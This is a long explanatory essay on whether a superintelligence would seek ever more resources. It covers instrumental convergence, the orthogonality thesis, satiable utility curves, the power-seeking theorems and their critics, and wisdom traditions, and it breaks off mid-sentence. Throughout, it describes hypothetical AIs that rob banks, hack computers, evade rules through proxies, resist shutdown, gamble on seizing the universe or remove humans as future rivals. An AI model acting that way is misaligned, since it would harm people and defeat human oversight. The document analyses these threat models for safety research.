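# Would a superintelligence be greedy for resources? Wisdom, natural selection and competition among many AIs

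## What would it mean for a superintelligence to be greedy?

Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would try to gather as much matter, energy, computing power and influence as it could. Some expect this of almost any capable agent, whatever its makers built it to do. Others think a mind wiser than ours might want less, since many human traditions teach that wisdom moderates desire. Still others think that competition among many AIs would determine how much each one takes, so what any single AI wants hardly matters. The disagreement is partly about the word "greedy", which can mean wanting resources for their own sake, gathering them as a means to other goals, or taking them in response to rivals. Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about the others.

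### Superintelligence and resources

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, among them social skill, scientific creativity and general wisdom. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and whether it runs on one computer, a network of them or even cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community. Although these can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and one ordinary person does better than they do in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) added an economic element, the ability to quickly bring about revolutionary advances across a very wide range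 of sectors. For the question of greed, it is enough to define a superintelligence as an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field.

A superintelligence would not be all-powerful. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Superintelligent* that it could not beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, even by playing optimally. It would also need energy to compute and matter to build things, which is why it might seek resources.

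A resource is anything an agent can acquire and put to many different uses. Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), an early and much-discussed argument about what AI systems would seek, listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives nearly the same list and explains that it is short because an agent with mature technology could turn these few things into almost anything else, including computers, defences and living beings. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for shaping what AI systems want, uses "resources" to mean money and computing power, which are less basic but are what an AI in a data centre would encounter first. Influence is also a resource, since an agent with influence over people, firms or governments can direct resources that it does not own.

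### What an agent wants, and what it wants it for

Saying that a machine "wants" something doesn't have to mean that it feels anything. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong uses an informal test, by which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, then making ice cream is one of its goals.

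Suppose that an AI runs a laboratory, and its owners have told it to find a malaria vaccine. It rents computers to help with the search. If it wants the vaccine for its own sake, the vaccine is a *final goal*. Renting computers is an *instrumental goal*, because the AI wants them only as a means to something else. If someone gave it a finished vaccine, it would no longer have a reason to rent them. Armstrong similarly argues that an AI would stop accumulating power and resources in general if it found better ways to achieve its goals.

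Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word misleadingly suggests a psychological urge that willpower may or may not resist. He notes that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet people with very different aims fill one out because failing to do so would get in the way of most of those aims. An AI could likewise pursue resources relentlessly because they serve its aims, without feeling any urge to do so.

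Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An AI could use that skill to search for a vaccine, count the grains of sand on a beach, or calculate the decimals of pi forever.

Armstrong, who defends the thesis, concedes that it is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down cannot function at all. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for an agent to function with. He argues that anyone who denies this narrower thesis must hold that there is some goal that no efficient real-world system could pursue. They must then also accept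 that a human society with huge resources, strong motivation and a million years to work on the problem would fail to build such a system, and that no training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. He admits that his arguments do not prove the thesis for AIs that people could actually build, but he thinks they make it more likely.

The main opposition comes from philosophers who think that reason itself carries moral commitments. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who starts from Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent, simply by being an agent, must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. If that were right, a sufficiently intelligent AI might decide through reasoning alone not to take what others need. Bostrom replies that even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system could be superb at planning yet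 lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This reply defends the thesis partly by defining "intelligence" narrowly, and it does not settle whether the kinds of AI that people are likely to build would have that faculty.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely they are. Even if we know a system is very intelligent, we can't conclude from that alone that it is above material things or that it loves having more. Bostrom lists "renunciation of material acquisitiveness" among the values that nobody can simply assume a superintelligence would share. His 1997 definition of superintelligence does include general wisdom, but wisdom there is a field of competence, like social skill. A system could give excellent advice on how to live contentedly with little while pursuing a final goal that needs a great deal.

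### Three kinds of greed

Suppose the laboratory's owners discover that their AI has rented every spare processor in the region, bought options on the output of a power station and begun lobbying the health ministry for a larger budget. We can reasonably call this greed, meaning a persistent drive to acquire more resources. "Drive" here means only a stable tendency, not a felt urge. There are three quite different possible explanations for it.

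The AI may *crave* resources. Perhaps its training rewarded growth in the laboratory's budget, and it came to value a growing budget for its own sake. It would then try just as hard to increase the budget after it had found the vaccine.

A superintelligence may also need resources for some other goal. If it wants only to develop a vaccine, more processors let it screen more candidate molecules. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. He argued that even a machine with such a harmless purpose would try to steal resources unless its designers took great care, because having more resources helps with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, including acquiring resources.

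The last explanation is *rivalry*. The AI could find the vaccine with half the processors and would otherwise leave the rest alone. But other laboratories have AIs too, and if it leaves processors on the market, those AIs will buy them, finish first and take its funding. So they all buy extra processors, though they might all prefer that everyone bought fewer. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar race among the human developers of AI, in which fear of losing leads each to spend less on safety. Rivalry can also work through selection, without any reasoning, if AIs that gather more resources outlast or outnumber those that gather less.

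A rivalrous AI also wants resources as a means, but it differs from an AI that needs them in what would make it stop buying. The rivalrous AI would stop if its competitors verifiably stopped. The AI that needs resources for a vaccine would stop once it had the vaccine or found a way to get one with fewer resources, whatever its competitors did. An AI that craves resources would keep buying in all of these cases.

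The owners cannot tell these cases apart by looking at the invoices, and the wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair:

- If the AI craves resources, the fault lies in its final goal, and the owners have to change the goal or find a way to live with it. Living with it is sometimes feasible. The argument of Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* is that developers should consider granting unintended wishes that cost little, because refusing them needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. That works only if the wish stays cheap.
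- If it needs them, the goal may be perfectly good. The owners can narrow the task, say when to stop, or supply a less hungry method.
- If rivals are the cause, retraining this one AI to hold back mostly hands its processors to the laboratory next door. Only something that binds all the laboratories at once would help.

The three are hard to separate in humans. Bostrom observes that people usually seek far more resources than their biological needs require, some for comfort, a great deal for status, mates, friends and influence, and some for altruistic or expensive projects. Seeking status is close to rivalry, since how much a person needs to rank highly depends on what others have. Before applying evidence that humans are greedy, or that they can learn not to be, to a machine, we therefore need to work out which of the three it concerns.

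### When enough is enough

A goal is *satiable* if more resources soon do almost nothing to help achieve it. Making one working vaccine is a roughly satiable goal, but computing as many decimals of pi as possible is not, because the next thousand processors are as useful as the last thousand.

Economists represent such differences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable the agent finds it. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AI systems towards a function of the form

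u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how fast the curve flattens. The value climbs steeply at first and then levels off just below 1, however large w becomes. The same curve serves for the laboratory if w is the number of processors. With α at 0.01, it compares as follows with a straight line that starts out equally steep:

| Processors | Value to an AI with a satiable goal | Value to an AI with an insatiable goal |
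| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 2 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 10 |

The first hundred processors give the satiable AI 63% of the value it could ever get from processors, and after five hundred it has almost nothing left to gain. For the other AI, the tenth hundred is worth as much as the first. Some goals fall in between, and diminishing returns alone don't make a goal satiable. If every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, each extra processor is worth less than the one before, but the total has no ceiling.

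The shape of the curve matters most when an agent has to choose between a small sure gain and a gamble on everything. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing control of the universe and will end up with nothing if it fails. *Risk-Averse AIs* calculates that if value rises in a straight line with resources, no offer of less than half the universe will keep the AI from trying. If value follows the flattening curve instead, with α at 0.01 and wealth in dollars, a promise of about $394 is enough, even if the AI thinks the promise has only a 51% chance of being kept, because $394 already provides about 98% of the value of the whole universe. The paper acknowledges that this works only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. An AI with a satiable goal would still rebel if it felt sure of winning.

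How soon depends on the size of α. If α is ten thousand times smaller, the AI treats gambles of around $1,000 almost exactly as a straight-line agent would, but about $3.94 million still outweighs the same even chance at the universe. Anyone who tested it only on small stakes would think it was insatiable.

For many human wants, each extra unit of resources seems to matter less than the last. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than accept a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. They also point out that in an economy 50 to 75 times the size of the world's in 2017, 5% of output would give every human $40,000 a year. If its own wants level off in this way, a very rich agent with even a slight concern for others could satisfy much of what they want with almost no loss to itself.

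Whether a goal is satiable is separate from the kind of greed involved. An AI might want exactly one thousand processors for their own sake and no more, while another might need unlimited resources because its final goal is to calculate as many decimals as possible. Competition can remove the limit on what an AI needs, even if its goal is satiable. The laboratory AI that wants one vaccine needs few resources for that goal, but if it must hold more processors than its competitors to survive, it needs at least one more than they have.

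### One power or many

The amount of rivalry depends on how power is distributed. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) introduced the term *singleton* for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge would be a singleton. So would a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced, provided the code coordinated behaviour closely enough. In a *multipolar world*, several independent agents hold substantial power.

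Whether AIs live in a singleton or a multipolar world depends on whether there is an effective authority above them, not on how many there are. A thousand laboratory AIs live in a singleton if an authority can actually allot the processors. They may compete hard for the vaccine, but none of them can corner the market. Even two AIs make a multipolar world if nobody is above them. Bostrom lists arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonise space among the things that a singleton could prevent and a world of many independent powers might not. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but called the question open.

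The distinction also limits how widely any one argument about greed applies. Bostrom's argument in *The Superintelligent Will* is clearest for an agent without rivals, and he grants that other powerful agents complicate matters in ways nobody yet fully understands. A latecomer might have no reason to expand because every resource is already taken, while fear of attack might lead an agent to expand far beyond what its goals require.

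The discussion therefore begins with a lone superintelligence, because without rivals only craving or need could make it greedy. Human history comes next. It is the longest record of clever agents who sometimes take less than they could, and it is evidence about whether wisdom, morality or institutions restrained them. The discussion then turns to whether competition among many AIs would override whatever restraint each of them had, and whether an agreement or a central authority could prevent that.

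## Would a superintelligence without rivals want ever more resources?

The best-known reason to expect a lone superintelligence to be greedy is instrumental convergence, the idea that resources would probably help an agent get whatever it wants. Hardly anyone disputes that resources are useful, but people disagree about whether a given agent would go after them and how much it would take before it stopped.

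### The argument from Omohundro and Bostrom

The argument in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) runs roughly as follows:

1. An intelligent system has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. A change that makes its software more efficient pays off for the rest of its existence, so the system will look for flaws in itself.
3. Inconsistent preferences are among the flaws it will find. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off.
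4. Without such flaws, the system acts like the rational agent of economics. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
5. More resources usually bring better outcomes within reach, so the system will try to get more.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explains why his chess-playing robot would want more resources. It could use money for chess books and tutors, and more computing power to search for moves. It could get both by robbing banks and breaking into computers. It would rather have resources early, because it can then use them for longer and nobody else can take them first. Most resources are in space, so it has a reason to explore space. Less worryingly, it also has a reason to develop better solar and fusion power. The robot behaves this way unless its goals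 give it a reason not to, so Omohundro proposes building in cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement.

The third step looks weakest for an agent without rivals. Inconsistencies do much of their harm when others exploit them, and a lone superintelligence has nobody to do so. Bostrom notes that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs, and may save itself some effort. Omohundro thinks a self-improving system would fix even weaknesses that nobody is exploiting yet, but only if the repair takes few enough resources. The conclusion about resources probably holds either way, because an agent doesn't need perfectly consistent preferences to recognize that a second power station would help.

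Bostrom also thinks that a superintelligence with no society to impress could easily use up more than one planet by thinking faster and for longer, or by simulating whole civilisations. He considers the natural objection that it would need only enough hardware to run its mind, and perhaps a pleasant virtual world, but thinks this badly underestimates what resources could do.

Expansion would meanwhile become far easier. Once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself using material it finds, it needs only one successful launch, because the copies can continue the expansion. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were worth very little. In Bostrom's example, an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still harvest distant stars to power computers that work out better ways of running the planet, and to build thicker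 defences around it. Impatience wouldn't stop it either, because an agent that cares less about later gains also cares less about later downsides. Bostrom expects the typical result to be a sphere of infrastructure growing at some fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach.

He allows exceptions. An agent that cannot travel through space easily may find that expansion isn't worth the effort, and one whose final goal includes avoiding some technology will not use it. A singleton that is unsure of its own unity might also avoid technologies that make rebellion easier. Self-copying probes light years from any supervision seem to be one such technology.

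### Gathering without an appetite

*Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that an AI would seek resources even without an evolved instinct for greed. It is answering the common objection that humans are greedy because evolution made them so, and AIs won't evolve as humans did. Its example is an AI steering a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI needs no survival instinct to keep the robot away from trucks, because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. Instinct is one way to produce self-preserving behavior in humans, and an AI would arrive at the same behavior another way. The supplement says the same of acquiring matter and energy, and adds that the danger comes from the behavior, whatever the reason for it.

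This answers the objection about evolved drives, but it doesn't show how much the AI would gather. That depends on how much its goal can use. The coffee robot has a reason to avoid trucks and perhaps to charge its battery, but it has no obvious use for a second robot, let alone a galaxy's resources.

### Where a satiable goal stops

Take an agent with a satiable goal, whose value follows the same flattening curve as the laboratory AI's did. With r for the resources it holds, in convenient units, the curve is

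V(r) = 1 − e^(−r)

The most the superintelligence can get is 1. At r = 10 it has all but e^(−10) of that, or about 0.0000454, so everything else in the universe would add less than 0.005% of the maximum.

Suppose that gathering each further unit also loses the agent some value, as the agent itself judges it, perhaps because gathering takes time away from the goal or carries some risk. When the agent has r units, further resources add value at a rate of e^(−r) per unit. If gathering a unit loses c, the agent should stop when e^(−r) has fallen to c, which happens at r = ln(1/c). If c is a thousandth of the maximum value, the agent stops at about 6.9 units. It stops at about 13.8 if c is a millionth, and 20.7 if c is a billionth. Making the loss a thousand times smaller therefore leads the agent to gather only about seven more units.

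An agent with a linear goal, V(r) = r, has no such stopping point. It values the trillionth unit of resources as much as the first, so it stops only when resources become too hard to acquire or run out.

The von Neumann probe complicates this because the agent uses nearly all the resources for it at the start. A satiable agent therefore has to compare the loss from launching with everything it still stands to gain. If the agent loses 0.00001 by launching, it should launch at r = 10, where it can still gain 0.0000454, but not at r = 12, where it can gain only about 0.000006. Bostrom is right that expansion can be worthwhile for marginal gains when it takes few resources, but with a satiable goal those gains shrink exponentially as r grows, and quite a small loss is enough to cancel them.

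The agent has a reason to stop, though, only if gathering more resources would set back its own goal in some way. If that goal gives no weight to the time, the risk or the harm to others, then even a gain of 0.0000454 is worth having.

### Checking the work and guarding the result

A more serious problem with the calculation is that it assumes the agent knows how well it has done. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent will keep checking, and keep acquiring resources to do so, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

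Suppose there is a 1% chance the agent has made a mistake, and each check has a 90% chance of correcting any remaining mistake. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points to its chance of success, the second 0.09, and so on. If each check reduces the agent's utility by a millionth of the value of success, the agent makes four checks and stops, because the fifth would add slightly less than a millionth. Under these assumptions, certainty is therefore another satiable good, and the agent tests endlessly only if checking has no downside at all. A designer could create a downside by giving the agent a slight preference for finishing.

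How much a superintelligence would want extra resources for protection depends on whether its goal can be finished or has to be maintained, and for how long. An agent that wants to produce one vaccine has nothing left to protect after delivering it. But suppose the agent wants a garden to exist for as long as possible. If the chance of losing the garden is one in a million each year, the agent can expect to keep it for about a million years. If extra defences cut that risk to one in a billion, it can expect to keep the garden for about a billion years. So even if the garden needs very little land, the agent would have reason to fortify the solar system.

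Humans could be one of the things the agent guards against. The post *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another if left alone, and the second could be a match for the first even if humanity isn't. So even a superintelligence without rivals can have a reason to control who can build AI, to prevent future competitors. Whether it also has a reason to take everything depends on how much easier it would be to watch people than to remove them, and the post suggests that taking humans apart might be easier.

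*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the book's supplement, gives a related reply about AIs that could, in principle, live well on resources beyond Earth. It points out that humans have plenty of land and still destroy chimpanzee habitat, because they can keep what they have and take more. An AI could likewise have both Earth and the rest of the universe. Sparing Earth would mean giving up little, but the AI would still need a reason to do it.

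This argument is convincing for a linear goal. For a satiable one, the loss from sparing Earth may be a tiny fraction of 0.005%, so a very weak reason to spare it would be enough, though the AI would still need to have one. Redwood Research, which favours granting AIs' wishes when they are easy to satisfy, accepts that this approach can't be scaled indefinitely to AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

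### What the power-seeking theorems prove

So far the argument has relied on examples, such as a chess robot or a coffee robot, that can be chosen to fit the conclusion. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by proving something about most goals at once. Thorstad clearly explains their main results in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), then criticises what people conclude from them.

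The model is like a board game with a finite number of positions, called *states*. From each state the agent can move to certain others. Each state has a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as, roughly, how much reward the agent could expect to collect from there onwards if it played perfectly, averaged over the different ways rewards might be assigned to states. To work out what happens for "most" goals, they take any assignment of rewards, shuffle which state gets which reward, and count how many of the shuffled versions give a particular result.

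They prove that if the futures available from one state include a copy of all those available from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second under at least as many shuffles as the reverse. They also prove that if two moves lead to separate regions, and one region contains a copy of the other, moving into the larger region is best at least as often as moving into the smaller one.

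A small example shows why. Suppose an agent must choose between a shutdown state, which it can never leave, and a room with two states that it can stay in or move between. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in some order, and the agent is very patient. It should choose shutdown only if shutdown has the reward of 3, which is true in two of the six possible orders, and enter the room in the other four. If the room had 99 states and there were 100 different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one percent of the orders. The agent usually avoids shutdown because the room has more states where the best reward could be, not because it fears shutdown.

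The theorems are correct about this, but they contain nothing about stars, factories or people. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from the results to conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others in their environment.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad thinks the wider debate repeatedly conflates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Only the last claim supports predictions of catastrophe, and he thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

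His first objection is that the theorems don't address whether an agent would want ever more resources. They suggest that an agent would avoid being shut down, which matters mainly once we already have a reason to think it is doing harm. "Power" in the model also just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales gains power when it becomes better placed to save them.

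He then challenges the counting of states by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, each of which stands for something harmless like counting sheep. If the example above had 1,000 such states in Dreamland and 99 in the room, the best reward would lie in Dreamland about 91% of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. Either this works and the danger is easy to fix, or it fails because a clever agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

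This seems to be a problem for using the theorems to make predictions. Turner and colleagues could reply that we should count states as different only if the differences matter to the agent. But then someone has to specify what the agent cares about, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed not to require that.

Thorstad's last objection is that shuffled goals are weak evidence about actual ones. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Shuffling those values can produce a man who prefers robbery, and if blackmail and murder are added to the options, most shuffles favour a crime. This doesn't show that he came close to being a criminal, because neither his upbringing nor an AI's training picks values by shuffling them.

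How reassuring this is depends on what training does instead, and Thorstad's case is weaker there. He discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with many keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. This is a small example of an agent pursuing a means for its own sake. Thorstad replies that the agent was very simple, and that systems trained on most of human knowledge are less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused for the right reasons. But this only shows how the model answers a question about an imaginary case. The orthogonality thesis implies that a system could understand that something is wrong and still not care, so good answers about morality are limited evidence about motives.

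He is more persuasive about how misaligned an AI must be to cause a catastrophe. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. If the most a goal can ever be worth is 1, and the agent counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 2, no quantity of resources will make the trade worthwhile. But if the goal's value grows linearly with resources, enough galaxies will outweigh any fixed loss.

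### Desires drawn at random

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* treats the argument more charitably. Gallow asks which choices we should expect from a perfectly rational superintelligence if we know nothing about its desires and treat them as a random draw from all possible desires.

He represents the agent's desires by assigning each complete way the world might turn out a number for how much the agent likes it. The numbers are drawn at random, with the same odds for every world, and each draw is independent of the others. Given any two options, the agent is then exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if the first is taking over the power grid and the second is not doing so.

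Biases appear when there are more than two options or more than one step. Gallow finds three.

An agent with random desires is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. The expected value of an option that might lead to many different worlds is an average over those worlds, and the average of many random numbers tends to land near the middle. An option that leads to one definite world can score very high or very low, so it is more often the best option and also more often the worst. If the desires follow a bell curve, the spread of an option's score is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for an even chance of two worlds and 0.5 for an even chance of four. In Gallow's illustration with three options, the agent's chances of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%, compared with 33% each if there were no bias.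 He also proves that, in a one-off choice among n options, each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen. With three options the minimum is 25%, so no option can have more than a 50% chance.

Suppose the agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its present desires lets it pick the better of two outcomes instead of getting only one. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same bell curve, it will keep its desires two times in three.

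Each day in one game, an agent can take that day's prize and end the game, or keep its choices open by waiting for the next prize. With ten prizes, the first has a one in ten chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent waits on the first day nine times in ten.

The last of these biases is not weak, but it is only weakly connected to resources. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, get the same choice again. All else equal, the agent is likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices. A preference for more choices is therefore different from a preference for survival, and also from a preference for wealth. Removing humanity might even leave the agent with fewer choices, since people would no longer present it with decisions. Becoming cleverer or acquiring new technology may well make the future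 harder to predict, in which case the bias towards leaving less to chance would count against both.

Gallow also distinguishes what is useful from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't trying to become one, because of the time it would take. An AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources, because you would have to wait longer for the milk. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is whatever the agent doesn't want, so the reply already assumes something about its desires. This answer only partly applies to Bostrom's point about probes, which is about how little matter and energy a launch takes, though whether the agent minds launching is a further question.

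These results are strong evidence against the idea that *any* possible desire leads to hoarding. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that most of the goals people would actually give an AI lead to it. Under Gallow's random draw, how much an agent values a world with a million vaccines is independent of how much it values a world with a million and one. But people ordinarily want things like more profit, faster proofs or fewer deaths, and the value of these goals rises steadily with the amount achieved. Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument, and says that we need empirical work on what future systems will want.

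### Agents moved by virtues or rules

Most of this assumes that the agent wants some outcome and chooses whatever brings it about. In *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven agents?*, an April 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, Matt MacDermott accepted that some version of the argument holds for pure consequentialists, agents that care only about outcomes. He asked whether it also holds for AIs whose basic motives are virtues.

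There is good reason to think they are different. An honest agent doesn't usually want the universe to contain as many honest statements as possible. It wants to be honest in what it is saying now, and more processors won't help with that. The models above either allow for such agents or don't cover them. In Gallow's model, an agent can have desires about its own acts as well as their results. In the simplified model of Turner and colleagues, rewards depend on which state the agent is in, so the model doesn't cover an agent that cares how it got there unless the state includes that history.

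But virtuous agents have projects too. A kind AI might want to cure malaria, then cancer, and then reduce the large amount of suffering that remains, wherever it exists. Its kindness and honesty would keep it from stealing processors, but not obviously from earning, borrowing and buying as many as it could. Virtue seems to protect better against ruthless acquisition than against acquisition in general, unless moderation is among the virtues. Ambition and diligence, which many people also admire, might lead it to acquire even more.

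The agent must also value the virtue for its own sake. Bostrom warns that an AI that cooperates only because it benefits from doing so would change its behaviour as soon as the benefit ended.

Rules have a different weakness, which is that an agent can look for ways around them. Omohundro considers giving a system a revulsion to altering its own code, and predicts that it would treat the revulsion as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building another agent to make the changes. Similarly, an AI with a strong desire for more computing and a rule against owning more than a thousand processors could persuade someone else to buy more and run its programs on them. The rule fails because the agent's other desires all give it reason to evade the rule. An agent that disliked having excessive influence would have little reason to seek a workaround, since the workaround would give it the influence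 it disliked.

### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a position between the two camps in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He disputes the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AIs seek power. Its proponents argue that AIs practise on many kinds of tasks, that gaining power helps with most of them, and that the AIs therefore learn to seek it as a general habit. Amodei replies that this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In particular, he says they assume that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that real models are psychologically much more complicated, with something like a range of personas picked up from human writing.

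He still sees reasons to worry about power-seeking. A model might absorb a power-hungry personality from fiction, or take some moral idea to a destructive extreme. In the first case, the AI would want power for its own sake rather than as a means to other goals, so showing that its other goals were modest wouldn't be reassuring.

The disagreement with the older argument is about whether that argument needs a single-minded agent. The chess robot is single-minded, but the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies only on the claim that an AI can probably get more of whatever it is steering towards if it has more matter and energy. That claim also applies to an AI with many goals, because it is still steering towards something.

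A mixed goal shows what complexity can and can't do. Suppose an AI's values are nearly all satiable, but it also has a faint liking for something without limit:

V(r) = (1 − e^(−r)) + 0.001r

The linear part hardly matters at first, but after about seven units it adds more per unit than everything else combined, and from then on it alone determines whether the AI wants more. An AI with many goals will still want more if even one of them is insatiable and none of the others counts against taking more. It helps if some do, as Thorstad's concern for other people counts against robbing the bank. Amodei's evidence that models have complicated motives is a good reason to doubt that greed is inevitable. But to expect restraint, we would need to know that some of those motives oppose taking more, and would still do so in a system far more capable than the ones Anthropic has studied.

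## Do wisdom traditions show that a wiser mind wants less?

Wisdom might give a superintelligence motives against taking more. Buddhist, Greek and Chinese thinkers all concluded that wanting without limit is a mistake. If they were right, a mind that is very good at avoiding mistakes might avoid this one too. Any sufficiently intelligent mind might correct the mistake if it is about how the world is, but if it is about what makes humans happy or good, it may not be a mistake for a machine.

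### Four accounts of having enough

The Buddha's first sermon, in the early scriptures known as the Pali canon, traces suffering to craving for sensual pleasure, for existence and for non-existence. His next sermon explains how craving can end. He goes through the body, feelings, perceptions, mental habits and consciousness, and asks whether each is permanent. None of them is, so nobody should regard any of them as "mine" or "my self", and a disciple who really sees this stops clinging to them. This is mainly a claim about knowledge, since craving rests on a false picture of the self it is supposed to satisfy. Acquiring that knowledge takes more than reading the sermon, because the Buddhist path also requires ethical conduct and long training of the mind.

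The same scriptures allow some acquisition. In a sermon to a young householder named Sigala, the Buddha advises him to live on a quarter of his wealth, put half into his work and save the rest for hard times.

Epicurus thought people keep acquiring because they have false beliefs about happiness. His *Letter to Menoeceus* divides desires into natural and empty ones, and says that only some of the natural ones are necessary for happiness, bodily comfort or life itself. He thought the greatest pleasure was to be free from pain and anxiety. Once someone has that, luxuries vary the pleasure but don't increase it. He therefore saw human happiness as a satiable goal that takes little to satisfy. The wealth people naturally need is limited and easy to get, but people with empty opinions want wealth without limit. He conceded in his *Principal Doctrines* that some people pursue fame to be safe from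 others, and that if it really made them safe, they would have obtained something naturally good.

In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle argues that wealth, properly understood, is a stock of tools for running a household or a city, and that no craft needs unlimited tools. A doctor pursues health without limit but doesn't want unlimited medicine, because the patient's health determines how much is useful. People who trade to make money no longer have such a measure of how much is enough. Aristotle thinks this is because they care about living rather than living well, and since their desire for life has no limit, they want unlimited means of sustaining it. His claim is mainly about virtue, because the measure of enough is a good life, and the *Nicomachean Ethics* treats grasping for more than one's share as a form of injustice.

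The argument that an end limits the means applies only when some finite amount of the means will achieve the end. Curing a patient meets that condition, but calculating all the decimals of pi doesn't. Aristotle's anxious trader also resembles the agent that fortifies the solar system to protect its garden, and that agent isn't obviously confused.

The *Daodejing*, a short Chinese classic that tradition attributes to Laozi, treats knowing what is enough and when to stop as practical knowledge that brings safety and a long life. Chapter 33 says that whoever knows what is enough is rich. Chapter 44 says that whoever knows when to stop avoids danger. Chapter 46 describes a badly governed world that breeds warhorses at its borders, then calls not knowing what is enough the greatest of disasters.

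The Tao Te Ching distinguishes wisdom from cleverness. Chapter 48 contrasts learning, which adds something every day, with following the Way, which removes something every day. In chapter 3, the wise ruler keeps the people free of both knowledge and desire. Taken at its word, the book gives no reason to expect the most intelligent mind to want the least.

Of the four accounts, the Buddhist one applies most naturally to a machine, because if belief in a permanent self is false, it is false for an AI as well. Epicurus's account depends on what relieves human pain, and Aristotle's on what makes a human life good.

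### A mind without a self

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, developed something close to this thought. *Satori* is the Zen Buddhist term for awakening. He asked how an AI might be better than us in kind, rather than just faster or larger, and suggested that it might escape our conviction that each of us is a self separate from the world. He describes several conditions that a mind can be in:

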